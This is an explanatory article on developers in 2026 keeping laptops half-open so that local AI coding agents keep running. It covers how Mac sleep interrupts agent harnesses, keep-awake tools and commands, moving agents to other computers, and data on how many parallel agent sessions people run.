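# Developers tethered to laptops by parallel AI coding agents

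## What did the reports of May 2026 describe?

A coding agent is an AI system that works towards a programming goal by itself, reading files, writing code, running commands and reacting to the results. In the spring of 2026, some people who used these agents began carrying their laptops around with the lid partly open, because shutting the lid normally puts a laptop to sleep, which stops the agent. They did this in offices and airports, and in at least one case at an ice rink.

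Business Insider published an article about the habit on 12 May 2026. On 14 May OpenAI announced that users could reach its coding agent, Codex, from the ChatGPT app on their phones. On 15 May the news outlet Semafor ran a short item that connected the two and suggested that the phone feature might solve the laptop problem. At least one remedy was already circulating. On 5 May the newsletter AI Builders Digest (2026) shared a "simple fix" that the product adviser Peter Yang had posted for keeping agents running on a MacBook.

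### One task, from request to finished change

An example of an agent doing a small job helps explain why anyone would carry a computer this way. Suppose a woman runs a recipe website and notices that a search for "creme brulee" finds nothing because the recipe's title has accents. She opens Codex in the folder that holds the site's code and asks it to make the search ignore accents.

Codex is a harness, a program that passes information to the model and carries out the model's commands. The model, which produces text, runs in OpenAI's data centre. The harness runs on her laptop, which also holds the website's files, so the laptop is the host machine.

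The harness sends her request to the model with a description of the available commands. The model replies with a command to look through the folder for the code that handles searches. The harness runs it on the laptop and returns the matches. The model's next reply is a command to read one file, and the reply after that contains new versions of a dozen lines, which the harness writes to the disk. The model then sends a command to run the site's tests, small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should. One test fails because the new lines strip the accents from whatever the visitor types but leave them in the stored titles. The harness returns the error message, and the model produces a second attempt.

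The woman hasn't been needed so far, but the second attempt relies on a package of ready-made code that her laptop lacks, and the harness is set to forbid downloads without her consent. The harness stops and displays the command, with a choice to allow or refuse it. An approval is her permission for an action that the agent may not take by itself. If she has gone to lunch, the job waits until she comes back. Once she allows the download, the tests pass and the harness shows her the finished change, line by line. She reads it, then keeps it or asks for something different.

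Everything in this exchange (the request, the file contents, the error message and her answer) belongs to one session, which is a continuing piece of work by one agent with its own instructions and history. OpenAI calls it a thread. If she now types "do the same for the ingredient list", the model receives the earlier history along with the new request, so she doesn't have to explain what "the same" means. She can also open a second or third session for unrelated jobs while the first is still running, and sessions that run at the same time like this are called parallel sessions.

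She therefore stays near the laptop for two reasons. It has to be awake because the harness and the files are on it, and she has to be within reach because the approvals appear on its screen.

Agents ask for approval because they have access to so much. Krebs on Security (2026), a computer security site, described agents in general as "autonomous programs that have access to the user's computer, files, online services". Approvals can also take up much of the day. In Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, a guide to the rival harness from the AI company Anthropic, the writer built a simple website in about an hour and then spent half a day adding a blog. Much of the blog work took place in browser tabs, where Claude Code was far slower and stopped for permission at every step. Someone doing a job like that cannot leave the laptop for long, even if it stays awake.

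### Who carried the laptops

Semafor described Business Insider's cases as "AI coders" who took half-open laptops "through airports, offices, and ice rinks". One of them supposed that onlookers saw her as "whatever the equivalent of an iPad kid is for a middle-aged woman" (an iPad kid is a child who is never without a tablet). Semafor called her an "AI user", which fits the mixture of people in the article better than "developer" does.

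In a passage of the Business Insider article that readers copied into a discussion forum, a father carries his laptop, still ajar, into the ice rink's changing room after his daughters' practice and puts it on a shelf. "I'm untying my girls' skates while looking back like: Is it done?" he told the reporter. Another copied passage described a school pupil who was building a start-up with an older cousin and used three harnesses: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode.

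The father's question suggests that he thought closing the lid would mostly lose him time, since a sleeping laptop would not have finished the job while he dealt with the skates. Others had also lost work. In May a small company put a tool for keeping agents running on Product Hunt, a site where makers present new products. One reader commented on the page, Product Hunt's *Holdor*, that Claude Code had lost progress partway through a run when the screen locked and the terminal connection dropped. The tool's maker wrote that he had found it "ridiculous to always take the laptop with you". Both had reasons to present the problem as serious, especially the maker, but the complaint about lost work is specific enough to take at face value.

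Semafor added some general claims of its own to Business Insider's cases. According to the item, it is hard for a person who uses a harness such as Codex to leave the computer, with "perhaps a dozen different projects running simultaneously" and agents to check on and steer. The dozen is one journalist's impression, not a measured average.

Other people's numbers from the same months vary too widely for an average to mean much. In The Star's *Sorry Mom, you're chatting with an AI agent, not your son* (2026), Tejas Bhakta, a start-up founder in San Francisco, talked about running four agents. *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says there are days he manages tens of thousands of AI agents at once* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, telling a conference in Aspen on 8 June, "This morning I was managing maybe a few hundred". He added that on some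 days it was thousands or tens of thousands. Cherny was talking about his own company's product, and he must have meant "managing" loosely, since giving each of ten thousand agents five seconds of attention would take almost fourteen hours.

Semafor, not OpenAI, also connected the half-open laptops with the new phone feature. Its writer had previously asked OpenAI about such a feature and had assumed it was coming. The writer cautiously said the feature "may solve this problem", but treated the two ties in the recipe example as one problem. Sending a message from a phone can replace being at the keyboard, but whether it removes the need to keep the lid open depends on which computer is running the agent. The writer ended by predicting that people would eventually be connected to teams of agents around the clock, much as mobile phones already make them reachable.

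### Mockery, suspicion and a third reading

Many readers thought the story was silly. HertzDentalBar posted a link to the Business Insider article on Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums, under the title *AI coders are carrying half-open laptops*, and the post drew more than two hundred comments. One commenter called it "literally a non-story" and told people to change their power settings so that closing the screen does nothing. That comment received 103 upvotes and four downvotes. The next commenter doubted that anyone who relied so heavily on AI would know how to use a computer.

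In June a programmer who goes by kageroumado presented an app in *Show HN*, on the forum Hacker News, that keeps a closed Mac awake only while an agent is working. The post recalled the wave of messages a month earlier about engineers in cafés and parks with their MacBooks propped half-open, and the snide replies recommending existing tools such as Amphetamine, a Mac app that prevents sleep. The advice was sound as far as it went, but some of the engineers already knew about Amphetamine. They had answered that they needed to keep their laptops awake only now and then, and that forgetting to switch the app off and finding a flat battery in the bag was worse. Their argument is reasonable, because someone who holds the lid open has no setting to undo and only has to shut the laptop. The habit looks foolish mainly to people who want the computer awake all the time, or who remember to change the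 setting back.

A commenter on Hacker News asked why these engineers did not simply have their agents write a program to keep the Mac awake while an agent was running and let it sleep afterwards, which is roughly what the app under discussion did.

Other readers suspected a pose. They argued that anyone who needed the machine to run with the lid shut would have changed the setting once, so the open laptop must be there for others to see. Someone else pointed out that office workers have been carrying open laptops to meetings for years. Neither remark is conclusive. The defence kageroumado recorded gives a practical motive for the habit, but someone with that motive could also enjoy being looked at. The woman with the iPad comparison does not seem to have expected admiration.

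One participant in the thread that HertzDentalBar had opened suspected advertising, writing, "It's an ad. You were reading an ad." Two days after Business Insider reported the complaint, OpenAI announced a product that appeared to address it. That timing is the only support for the suspicion. Peter Yang's fix was circulating a week before the article, so marketers are unlikely to have invented the problem. The article did name commercial products, but any account of these developers would have to.

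One participant in HertzDentalBar's thread thought the real story was "the people addicted to the AI use" rather than the laptops. That reply got 27 votes, about a quarter as many as the advice on power settings. "Addicted" is a forum commenter's word and not a diagnosis, but some users had described themselves in similar terms months before anyone wrote about laptop lids. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on Skippy, an agent he ran on a Mac mini at home. When the machine went offline for six hours, Diamandis wrote, "I felt withdrawal". In March, Bhakta, the founder with the four agents, told a reporter that when he had none running he felt "this angst" about the work he could be getting done.

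Both men were enthusiasts describing something they liked, and Diamandis was probably exaggerating for effect. His case is still useful because he was using a Mac mini, a small desktop computer with no lid or battery. If he felt drawn to his agent anyway, then better power settings would remove the need to keep laptops half-open but wouldn't make developers feel less drawn to their agents.

### How common was it?

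A few cases are enough to show that the behaviour existed. Business Insider quoted people who did it, and kageroumado separately recalled the posts and the quarrel over them. Other developers also wanted work to continue while they moved about. In *My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026*, the programmer Denicola (2026) listed as requirements that his agents keep working when he closes his laptop to go somewhere else and stop for approval as seldom as possible, so that he can run several jobs at once and step away. In November, Toppa (2026) described in *AI coding on the go* how he left a shared office in the evening with Claude Code still working. To keep his Mac awake for a set time with the lid closed, he adapted a script from a 2017 post on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. He warned readers not to put the computer in a sealed sleeve, where it might get hot.

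These reports don't establish how many people carried their laptops half-open. Journalists look for people who do striking things, and people who don't do them have no reason to post about it. The closest figure is 1.6 million Codex users, from a Fortune headline around March 2026, but that includes everyone who used the tool, wherever and however they used it. The anecdotes would fit 1,600 such people (one in a thousand of those users) or 80,000 (one in twenty) equally well. Semafor called the habit a "very real symptom of this AI era". The evidence showed that the habit was real, but a count would be needed to show that it was a symptom of the era.

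Such a count would also have to include developers who solved the same problem without keeping their laptops half open. Toppa's Mac stays awake with its lid shut on his way home, so it looks like any other closed laptop. Denicola moved his agents to an always-on computer at home, and can now have them fix faults in live software from his phone on a train.

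## Why does closing a laptop stop a coding agent?

Closing a laptop puts it to sleep, which stops every program on it, including the agent's harness. The model still runs in its data centre, but it cannot read files or run tests on a sleeping laptop.

According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the part of Codex on the user's computer, called the harness, sends the conversation so far in a web request each time it needs a reply from the model. The harness also decides when the job is over, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that Codex can work with models from elsewhere. If one of those ran on the laptop, sleep would stop the model as well.

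### Where the cycle breaks

In the recipe example, the model replied with a command to run the website's tests. The harness ran them on the laptop and returned the error message. If the laptop goes to sleep, it can interrupt that exchange at several points.

Suppose the woman shuts the lid while the tests are running. The operating system suspends both the test program and the harness, and when she opens the lid, the tests carry on from the same point. According to Kanaries' *How to Make Mac Not Sleep*, a guide that also promotes a keep-awake app, sleep freezes a task, but a command in the middle of a test or a network call can still end in an error on waking. For example, a test that allows five seconds for an answer may time out because forty minutes have passed.

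If she shuts the lid while the model's reply is arriving, the connection to the data centre breaks. According to Anthropic's documentation, what Claude Code does next depends on how much of the reply had arrived. If the model had completed nothing, the harness sends the request again. If the model had finished its thinking but had not begun an answer or a command, the harness tries up to twice more before giving up. If the reply already contained a complete command, the harness doesn't repeat the request, because the laptop might then run the same command twice. That would be harmless for the recipe site's tests but not for an email to all its subscribers. Instead, the harness keeps what arrived, runs the finished commands and continues from their results.

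She loses nothing if she shuts the lid while the harness is waiting for her approval, since the agent had already stopped.

Most of the work therefore survives. By default, a sleeping Mac laptop keeps its memory powered and also saves a copy of it to disk, according to *PMSET(1)*, Apple's manual for the command that changes power settings. The open programs are still there when the laptop wakes, and the files the agent has changed are already on the disk. Codex also stores its conversations in a database, so a user can resume one even after the program has shut down, according to *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026).

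The harness has to rebuild its network connections, and someone may have to repeat a command that failed. Scheduled jobs fare worse. If a Mac sleeps through the time set for a task in the Claude desktop app, the app skips that run, according to bartdudzic (2026), in *Claude scheduled tasks not running on Mac?*

The maker of Smart NoSleep, another keep-awake app, complained on Product Hunt that closing the lid "kills my AI agent mid-task" and could wipe out a 20-minute run. Under the recovery rules Anthropic now documents, a developer would usually lose the time the laptop spent asleep and perhaps one interrupted step. That can still matter to someone who expected to find the job finished.

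Sleep is only one possible cause. *Why does Claude Code keep stopping?* (bartdudzic, 2026) lists four more: a usage limit, a request for approval, a lost network connection and the Claude Code program itself exiting. A locked screen is not on the list, and programs keep running while the screen is locked. The reader mentioned earlier, who lost progress when the screen locked and the terminal connection dropped, may therefore have blamed the wrong event.

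### Idle sleep and lid-close sleep

A Mac goes into idle sleep after a set number of minutes without use. It goes into lid-close sleep when someone shuts it, even if it is busy. Much of the advice people gave owners of half-open laptops would have prevented only idle sleep.

The usual recommendation is `caffeinate`, a command that Apple has included with every Mac since 2012. Johnson (2026) explains in *macOS* that typing it in front of another command keeps the computer awake until that command finishes. Typed alone, it works until the user cancels it. The command creates what Apple calls an assertion, which tells the operating system that a program needs the computer to stay awake. According to Apple's manual, *man caffeinate*, the default assertion prevents idle sleep. It doesn't prevent sleep when the lid closes because, as Johnson writes, it "holds off the idle timers, not the lid switch".

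Sources disagree about whether `caffeinate` can keep a closed Mac awake on mains power. Toppa, the developer who leaves his shared office with Claude Code still working, wrote that it can, but only when the Mac is plugged in. According to Kanaries' guide, no form of the command can override the lid. Apple's manual lists an option, `-s`, that prevents the system from sleeping and is valid only on mains power, but the entry doesn't mention the lid. Toppa and Kanaries agree that an unplugged Mac, such as one carried through an airport, sleeps when closed even if `caffeinate` is running.

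A different command does keep it awake:

`sudo pmset -a disablesleep 1`

Here `sudo` runs the command with administrator powers, `pmset` changes the power settings, and `-a` applies the change on both battery and mains power. The Mac then stays awake with its lid shut and nothing plugged in. The same command with a 0 at the end restores normal sleep. The documentation for Crafter's *awake*, a tool built around this setting, describes it as the only switch that still works when the lid is closed.

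Apple's manual for `pmset` documents a setting that wakes the computer when the lid opens, but not `disablesleep`, the option developers rely on. According to the manual, `pmset` saves every change in a system-wide file, so the setting stays on after the job ends. If someone forgets to reverse it, their Mac can still be awake in a bag days later. Smart NoSleep's maker left the app on overnight and found that `disablesleep` also turns off the sleep that normally protects a nearly empty battery, so the Mac ran down to 0% and shut off.

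Macs also have a normal mode for working while closed, which users call clamshell mode. It requires a charger, an external monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, according to Kasiya (2026) in *This Open-Source App Keeps Your MacBook Awake Even With The Screen Closed*. A post on Apple's community forum, *How to use Clamshell (closed laptop) mode with a Macbook* (2024), lists the same equipment and explains that pressing a key on the keyboard wakes the closed computer. The top-ranked reply in an older thread there, *Using the mac with an external display* (2020), says the laptop must stay plugged in. Kanaries' guide adds that mains power is not enough without a display.

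Some people plug in a small adapter that imitates a monitor. One Hacker News commenter who had bought one still found the Mac asleep "many times". kageroumado replied that the trick works only on mains power, so it wouldn't help in a café without a free socket.

| | Lid open, nobody typing | Lid shut, on battery | Lid shut, mains power only | Lid shut, mains power and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
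| Normal settings | Sleeps after a delay | Sleeps | Sleeps | Works; may sleep when idle |
| `caffeinate` | Stays awake | Sleeps | Sources disagree | Stays awake |
| `disablesleep 1` | Stays awake | Stays awake | Stays awake | Stays awake |

Windows is simpler because users can choose in the settings that closing the lid does nothing, as Kasiya notes. On most Linux laptops, setting `HandleLidSwitch` to `ignore` in the login service's configuration has the same effect. The popular forum comment telling people to change their power settings was therefore good advice for Windows and Linux users. The Mac's settings have an option to prevent automatic sleep on mains power while the display is off, but it affects only idle sleep, not sleep caused by closing the lid.

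### The argument for leaving it open

Another common recommendation in May was tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session running after the user disconnects. It is useful when the agent runs on another computer, such as a server the developer logs in to from a laptop. Closing the laptop drops the connection, but tmux keeps the agent running on the server, and the developer can reconnect later. If the agent runs on the laptop itself, closing the laptop suspends both tmux and the agent.

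Solmaz (2026), in *Keeping a workstation + terminal device is more feasible for running agents*, reproduced and answered a defence of leaving the lid open by a programmer called ChadNauseam. ChadNauseam wrote that Macs don't kill programs when the lid shuts, so a tool that protects programs from being killed solves nothing, and asked anyone who thought the settings window had an option to ignore the lid to post a screenshot. ChadNauseam knew about `disablesleep` and Amphetamine but nearly always wanted the laptop to sleep when shut, for example in a backpack on the ride home. Leaving the lid open was free, needed no setup and was "impossible to leave in the wrong state by accident".

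That last claim is the best part of the argument, since shutting the laptop restores normal sleep. "Zero setup" is a slight exaggeration, because an open lid doesn't prevent idle sleep, and ChadNauseam also used `caffeinate` for that. But closing the lid overrides `caffeinate`, so forgetting to turn it off does no harm when the laptop is in a bag, whereas forgetting to turn off `disablesleep` does. *Closing the Lid Shouldn't Break the Agent* (claudenews, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in October and suggested leaving the laptop open and plugged in before resorting to `pmset`.

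The argument is weaker for someone walking around. A laptop taken out of range of the office Wi-Fi loses its connection to the model whether it is open or shut. Toppa advises switching to the phone's connection before setting off. Carrying an open laptop also occupies a hand, exposes the screen to strangers and makes a fall more likely. Smart NoSleep's maker had spent three months holding one "like a waiter holds a tray", including in lifts and on trips to the toilet. Solmaz would rather not carry an important computer everywhere, in case something happens to it.

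ChadNauseam also assumed that a person has to remember to switch normal sleep back on. Several programmers wrote software that does this automatically.

### Letting the agent control sleep

Adrafinil, the app that kageroumado released in June, installs hooks in Claude Code, Codex and other harnesses. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at moments such as the start or end of a job. Adrafinil sets `disablesleep` to 1 when an agent starts work and back to 0 when the agent finishes, so that the Mac can sleep again.

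The app also lets the Mac sleep again if the battery runs low, a timer runs out or the computer exceeds a temperature the user chooses, such as 60°C. The menu bar shows whether the app is active, and a chime sounds when the lid closes to confirm that the Mac will stay awake. Only one of the app's four programs has administrator privileges, and it can only block or allow sleep, which limits the damage a fault elsewhere in the app could cause.

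A commenter objected that Amphetamine can already stop keeping the Mac awake when another app closes. kageroumado answered that Claude Code and Codex normally stay open after a job, waiting for the user's next message, so Amphetamine would keep the Mac awake long after the agent had finished. Amphetamine could do the same as Adrafinil if its user added hooks and scripts. meshulga's *agentawake* describes a tool that works much like Adrafinil. One hook writes a marker when the user submits a request, and another removes it when the agent's turn ends.

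Hooks can go wrong too. claudenews worried that a hung process would never trigger the hook that allows sleep. An unanswered approval request could have a similar effect, because the agent's turn hasn't ended. Unless the tool handles that case separately, the Mac might stay awake in a bag until the battery or temperature limit puts it to sleep.

Commenters in kageroumado's thread disagreed about whether a laptop running in a bag overheats. One said that a laptop left running in a backpack fifteen years earlier had overheated and shut down several times. Another thought this had been true of Macs with Intel processors but not of newer ones with Apple's own chips, and a third asked why many of the newer ones still had fans. Nobody gave measurements. The model runs elsewhere, so the laptop spends much of its time waiting, but building a large program or running its tests can keep the processor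 busy for minutes at a time. *The pros and cons of using your laptop with the lid closed* (Aldea, 2026) lists airflow and dust among the things to consider even on a desk, where a laptop gets more air than in a sealed sleeve.

The harnesses have their own sleep settings, whose names could mislead people into thinking they cover a closed lid. In April, three weeks before the Business Insider article, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Codex settings* (2026) recommended an option called "Prevent sleep while running" for longer tasks and warned that Codex might stop if the computer slept. In the terminal version of Codex, the option added by *feat(tui): prevent macOS idle sleep while turns run* prevents only idle sleep. It has the same effect as `caffeinate -i`, lasts only for the agent's turn, and was off by default. When it was added, it did nothing on Windows or Linux. According to the programmers' notes,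 the desktop app's option uses an equivalent power assertion.

Claude Code runs `caffeinate` for five minutes at a time and renews it until the turn ends, according to kageroumado. The Claude desktop app has a "Keep computer awake" setting, but bartdudzic says it doesn't prevent sleep when the lid is closed. A developer could turn on this recommended option, shut the laptop and later find that the agent had done nothing. The alternative, `disablesleep`, requires an administrator's password and could leave a customer's computer running in a bag, which is probably why large companies avoid it.

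### Moving the work to another computer

Developers can close their laptops without stopping their agents if another computer is the host machine. Solmaz recommended a powerful home computer, costing $3,000 to $5,000, and a cheap laptop for connecting to it, costing $600 to $1,500. Ideally, the home computer would have 128 gigabytes of memory, because parallel sessions may all build and test software at once. Denicola had already chosen a similar arrangement, with agents running on a computer at home.

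A home computer can do nearly anything the laptop could, including building iPhone apps if it is a Mac. But it needs a reliable internet connection and a place to keep it, which Solmaz admitted was "bad news for digital nomads". It can also go offline, as Peter Diamandis's Mac mini did for six hours.

Developers can rent a server instead of buying a workstation. ChadNauseam asked why anyone with a $3,000 MacBook on the desk would use "a shitty computer far away", meaning a small server rented for $5 a month. Solmaz priced a larger one, with 128 gigabytes of memory, at $120 a month or more from the hosting company Hetzner. A machine that could also run AI models would cost at least a few hundred dollars a month, or roughly the price of the home workstation every year, so Solmaz concluded that buying was better.

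That conclusion depends on wanting to run models at home. Codex and Claude Code normally use models in a data centre, so their users can rent the cheaper machine. At $120 a month, the rent takes 25 months to reach $3,000 and almost 42 months to reach $5,000, before counting the home computer's electricity. Renting looks better for someone who is unsure how long they will work this way.

The more serious objection to a server is that some work is hard to do on one. ChadNauseam guessed that 90% of development outside the largest technology companies happens on the programmer's own computer, and called remote work on games and iPhone apps "simply impossible". That overstates the difficulty, but Apple's tools for building iPhone apps run only on Macs, while an ordinary rented server runs Linux. Some companies rent out Macs, but a developer who wants to try an app on a physical phone still has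 to transfer it from the rented Mac. Game development often requires a good graphics card and someone watching the screen for stutters and delays.

With a cloud agent, the provider runs the computer as well as the model, so the user has no machine to buy or look after and pays only the provider's charges. According to Kanaries' guide, Codex tasks that start in OpenAI's cloud and Claude Code sessions on the web continue when the laptop is closed or switched off. They can't use files that exist only on the laptop, so bartdudzic recommends Claude's cloud schedule only for tasks that need no local files. The woman could easily move the recipe site's code to a cloud agent, but a test that relied on a database on her laptop would fail until she copied the database across. The provider also chooses the operating system, so a cloud agent may be no better than a rented server for building an iPhone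 app.

### Six months later

The problem persisted into the autumn. On 20 October Kasiya introduced readers to Insomnia, a free app that keeps a closed Mac awake for a chosen time, and gave "running a long AI workflow" as one reason to use it. The same day, Keep Mac Awake's *Run Claude Code or Codex overnight on a MacBook* (2026) offered a checklist for leaving an agent unattended overnight, covering power, the network and the agent's permissions. It recommended the company's own app, which by default lets a Mac on battery sleep when the charge falls to 20%. On 29 October another developer launched AfterLid, which combines a keep-awake tool with a phone app and costs from $4.99 a month.

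Sellers like these have an interest in making the problem look common. AfterLid's page on Awesome Indie showed five upvotes and 281 views, so launching a product is not evidence that many people wanted it. But the sellers were right that a MacBook on battery still slept when its owner shut the lid. The sleep settings in Codex and Claude Code were not designed to prevent that.

Toppa was not selling anything when he wrote about the problem on 26 November. His script restored the old sleep settings automatically, but he admitted that he had forgotten more than once to switch to his phone's connection or to keep the laptop out of a sealed sleeve.

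## Why do developers run many agents at once?

Developers run several agents mainly because waiting for one is dull. If a developer gives an agent a twelve-minute job on her recipe website, she can have a second agent repair the site's print layout while the first one works.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran more than two sessions at once. They consistently gave idle time as their reason for starting another. "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen," one said. Another recalled the old joke about programmers slacking off while their code compiles, but said that with five or six agents running, they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

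The length of the wait depends on the size of the job. Jellyfish, a company that measures the output of programming teams, found in *AI Agent Autonomy* that the average session is very short and that only the top 0.1% run for more than an hour. But an employee of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has agents that sometimes work alone for one to three hours or more after he writes detailed plans and checking instructions, according to METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026).

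People are giving coding agents bigger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's records to study how people use Codex, with a model estimating how long each request would take an experienced person. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

Developers often give the second agent a smaller job. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, the programmer Simon Willison says he can review and finish only one significant change at a time, but can start research and maintenance tasks alongside it without much extra effort. Several of the people at Microsoft worked similarly, following one session closely and looking at others later.

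### How agents share one project

Two agents that edit the same folder can easily spoil each other's work. Suppose the first agent is halfway through changing the recipe site's search when the second, which is repairing the print layout, runs the tests. The tests fail because the search is unfinished, and the second agent may try to fix code that the first is still writing.

The usual remedy is a worktree, a feature of git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. The command looks like this:

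`git worktree add -b print-layout ../print-layout`

A Git worktree is a second folder containing the site's files, on a new branch, which is a separate line of changes. The two folders share one history, but an edit in one doesn't appear in the other, so one agent's mistakes don't break the other's copy. Worktrees separate only the files, so if both agents start the website to test it, they may still try to use the same network port or alter the same test database.

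When both jobs are done, the woman has to merge their branches. Git compares each branch with the last version they had in common. It combines changes to different places automatically, and stops if both branches changed the same lines. On a shared project, developers usually propose a merge in a pull request so others can review the changes first.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three ways a merge can go wrong. In a textual conflict, git stops the merge, for example because both agents rewrote the same line of the search code. In a build conflict, git merges the branches but the program no longer compiles. One agent might have changed the search function to require the visitor's language, while the other added a search box that doesn't supply it. A semantic conflict is harder to notice because the merged program runs but gives wrong answers.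 If one agent converts the stored recipes from cups to grams while another writes a shopping list that assumes cups, the site could list 240 grams of flour as 240 cups.

Xu and colleagues measured how often textual conflicts occur by having git try to merge pairs of agent-written pull requests that were open at the same time in the same project. Git found conflicts in 119 of 601 pairs (19.8%) from the same product, such as two from Codex, and in 48 of 115 pairs (41.7%) from different products. In many of these conflicts, one branch had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Git can't detect build or semantic conflicts, so the true conflict rate is higher.

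The risk of conflict grows faster than the number of agents. Three branches form three pairs, and if each pair has a 19.8% chance of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict is 48%. With four branches and six pairs, it is 73%. These figures treat the pairs as independent, which they aren't quite, and a developer who chooses unrelated jobs should have fewer conflicts. Eleven of the 14 people Long and colleagues interviewed deliberately divided the work so that no two agents touched the same files. Two others ran parallel sessions only on separate projects. The last accepted the overlaps and resolved the conflicts afterwards.

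### How the tools changed

Claude Code at first ran on the user's own computer, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, so a developer who wanted three agents opened three terminal windows. In May 2025 OpenAI released Codex as a cloud agent used from a browser. Each task had its own copy of the code, so a user could hand over several tasks and return to several proposed changes. GitHub, where many developers store their code, introduced a similar service that month. A user could assign a reported bug to its Copilot agent and receive a pull request. In October 2025 Cursor, an AI code editor, let users run up to eight agents at once in separate worktrees or on remote machines.

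On 2 February 2026, OpenAI released the Codex desktop app for Macs, which it called "a command center for agents". The app lists sessions by project, shows the changes each agent has made, and creates worktrees so that users don't have to learn the git commands. OpenAI promised that several agents could work on the same code "without conflicts", though conflicts can still arise when their changes are merged. Anthropic had released a similar desktop app in January for people who don't program (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*).

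The desktop app made it easy to run many agents on the laptop itself, whereas the 2025 cloud version hadn't needed the laptop. An April update, announced in OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), also let several agents operate the Mac's other apps while its owner worked. OpenAI knew that the laptop had to stay open, and in February it had said it was building a way for scheduled Codex jobs to run in the cloud, "not just when your computer is open". Three months after that statement, Business Insider found that people were carrying their laptops around open.

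Other companies were also making parallel work easier. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, previewed Air, an app that runs agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google side by side. By the middle of the year, Claude Code had four ways to run agents in parallel, according to *Stop Running One Agent at a Time* (2026). In one of them, the agent itself starts subagents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a subagent in Codex as a separate agent that receives a job from the main agent, keeps its own conversation and reports back when it finishes. In one of that study's set-ups, the instructions asked the main agent to use up to 20 subagents. A person can therefore run 21 agents while looking after only one session, which may be how some people reach very large totals.

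### How many sessions do people run?

Most people who use coding agents run one or two at a time, far fewer than the dozen projects in Semafor's item. In a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, described in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 69% said they currently used a single agent, 17% used several specialised ones, and 16% used several that overlapped or worked together.

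Usage records are better evidence than a survey because they don't rely on people to remember or define what they did. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex sessions each user had working at once during a week in June, ignoring overlaps of less than 30 seconds. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers 30 days of Claude Code use. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January.

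| Source | People | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | Codex users with individual accounts | Peak in a week | 63.9% never ran two at once |
| Johnston and colleagues | Codex users with organisational accounts | Peak in a week | 67.4% never ran two at once |
| Johnston and colleagues | OpenAI's own staff | Peak in a week | 10.7% never ran two at once; 28.6% reached five or more |
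| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code users | Peak in 30 days | 84% reached one or two; 11.4% three; 4.7% four or more |
| METR | Seven technical staff | Average while at least one was working | Median 1.26; highest 2.32 |
| Long and colleagues | 14 experienced parallel users | Usual number | Three, for 8 of the 14 |

More than half of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two sessions working at once. Even that figure overstates how much people work in parallel, because it reflects each person's busiest moment. In the Jellyfish data, only 6.1% of all active time involved more than one agent. People who had at some point run four or more agents still spent over 80% of their time with one.

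Among people who program with agents all day, three at once is probably a better guess than one. Each company's records cover a single product, so the school pupil with three harnesses could have had three agents working and appeared in each set of records as a person with one. The records also include people who hardly use the tools. In the Jellyfish data, the median user who never ran two agents at once was active for 0.7 hours in the month, against 32.5 hours for those who reached four or more. Most of the Microsoft group also reported running three, though Long and colleagues had recruited them because they ran parallel sessions.

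Well-known accounts describe much larger numbers. *Parallel coding agents changing developer workflow* mentions people with up to 15 agents on a project, and one of the Microsoft group had given small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. METR's heaviest user helps to reconcile such accounts with the usage data, because someone watching him would count every open session as an agent. He often has ten or more terminal sessions open, but on average only 2.32 main agents were working. The others had finished or were waiting for him.

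The heaviest users are exceptions. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day, the equivalent of almost three agents running around the clock. The median employee ran 2.5 hours.

### Usage limits

Subscriptions may give developers another reason to start a second agent. Wombatech's *Claude Code Usage Limits (2026)* (2026) explains that a subscriber who sends a first message to Claude at 9 a.m. starts a session that lasts until 2 p.m., and that all use in that time, in Claude Code or in ordinary chat, counts toward the same allowance. According to Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic doesn't charge separately for use within the allowance, so a second agent costs nothing extra until the subscriber reaches the limit. A developer whose only agent has used a third of the allowance by 2 p.m. might feel that the rest was wasted.

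The reasoning is weaker than it looks because there is also a weekly limit, described in SparkFabrik's company handbook, *Claude Code Usage*. Someone who filled every five-hour window might have nothing left by midweek. There is good evidence that heavy users run into these limits. *Shipping with Claude Code* is by a developer whose problem was too little capacity rather than unused capacity. He pays for two subscriptions because one account's weekly allowance wasn't enough for his parallel agents.

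There is little evidence that developers run many agents because they feel unused allowances are wasted. One member of the Microsoft group spoke of "wasting my agent's time" when a session sat unanswered, but that concern, like the angst of Tejas Bhakta, the founder with four agents, was about idle agents rather than unused allowances. OpenAI's employees have no usage limit, and so no expiring allowance to use up, yet they run far more parallel sessions than its customers. This suggests that plentiful capacity encourages parallel work more than the fear of losing it does. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the employees are also unusually skilled with the tools and work for the company that makes them.

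### Tokenmaxxing

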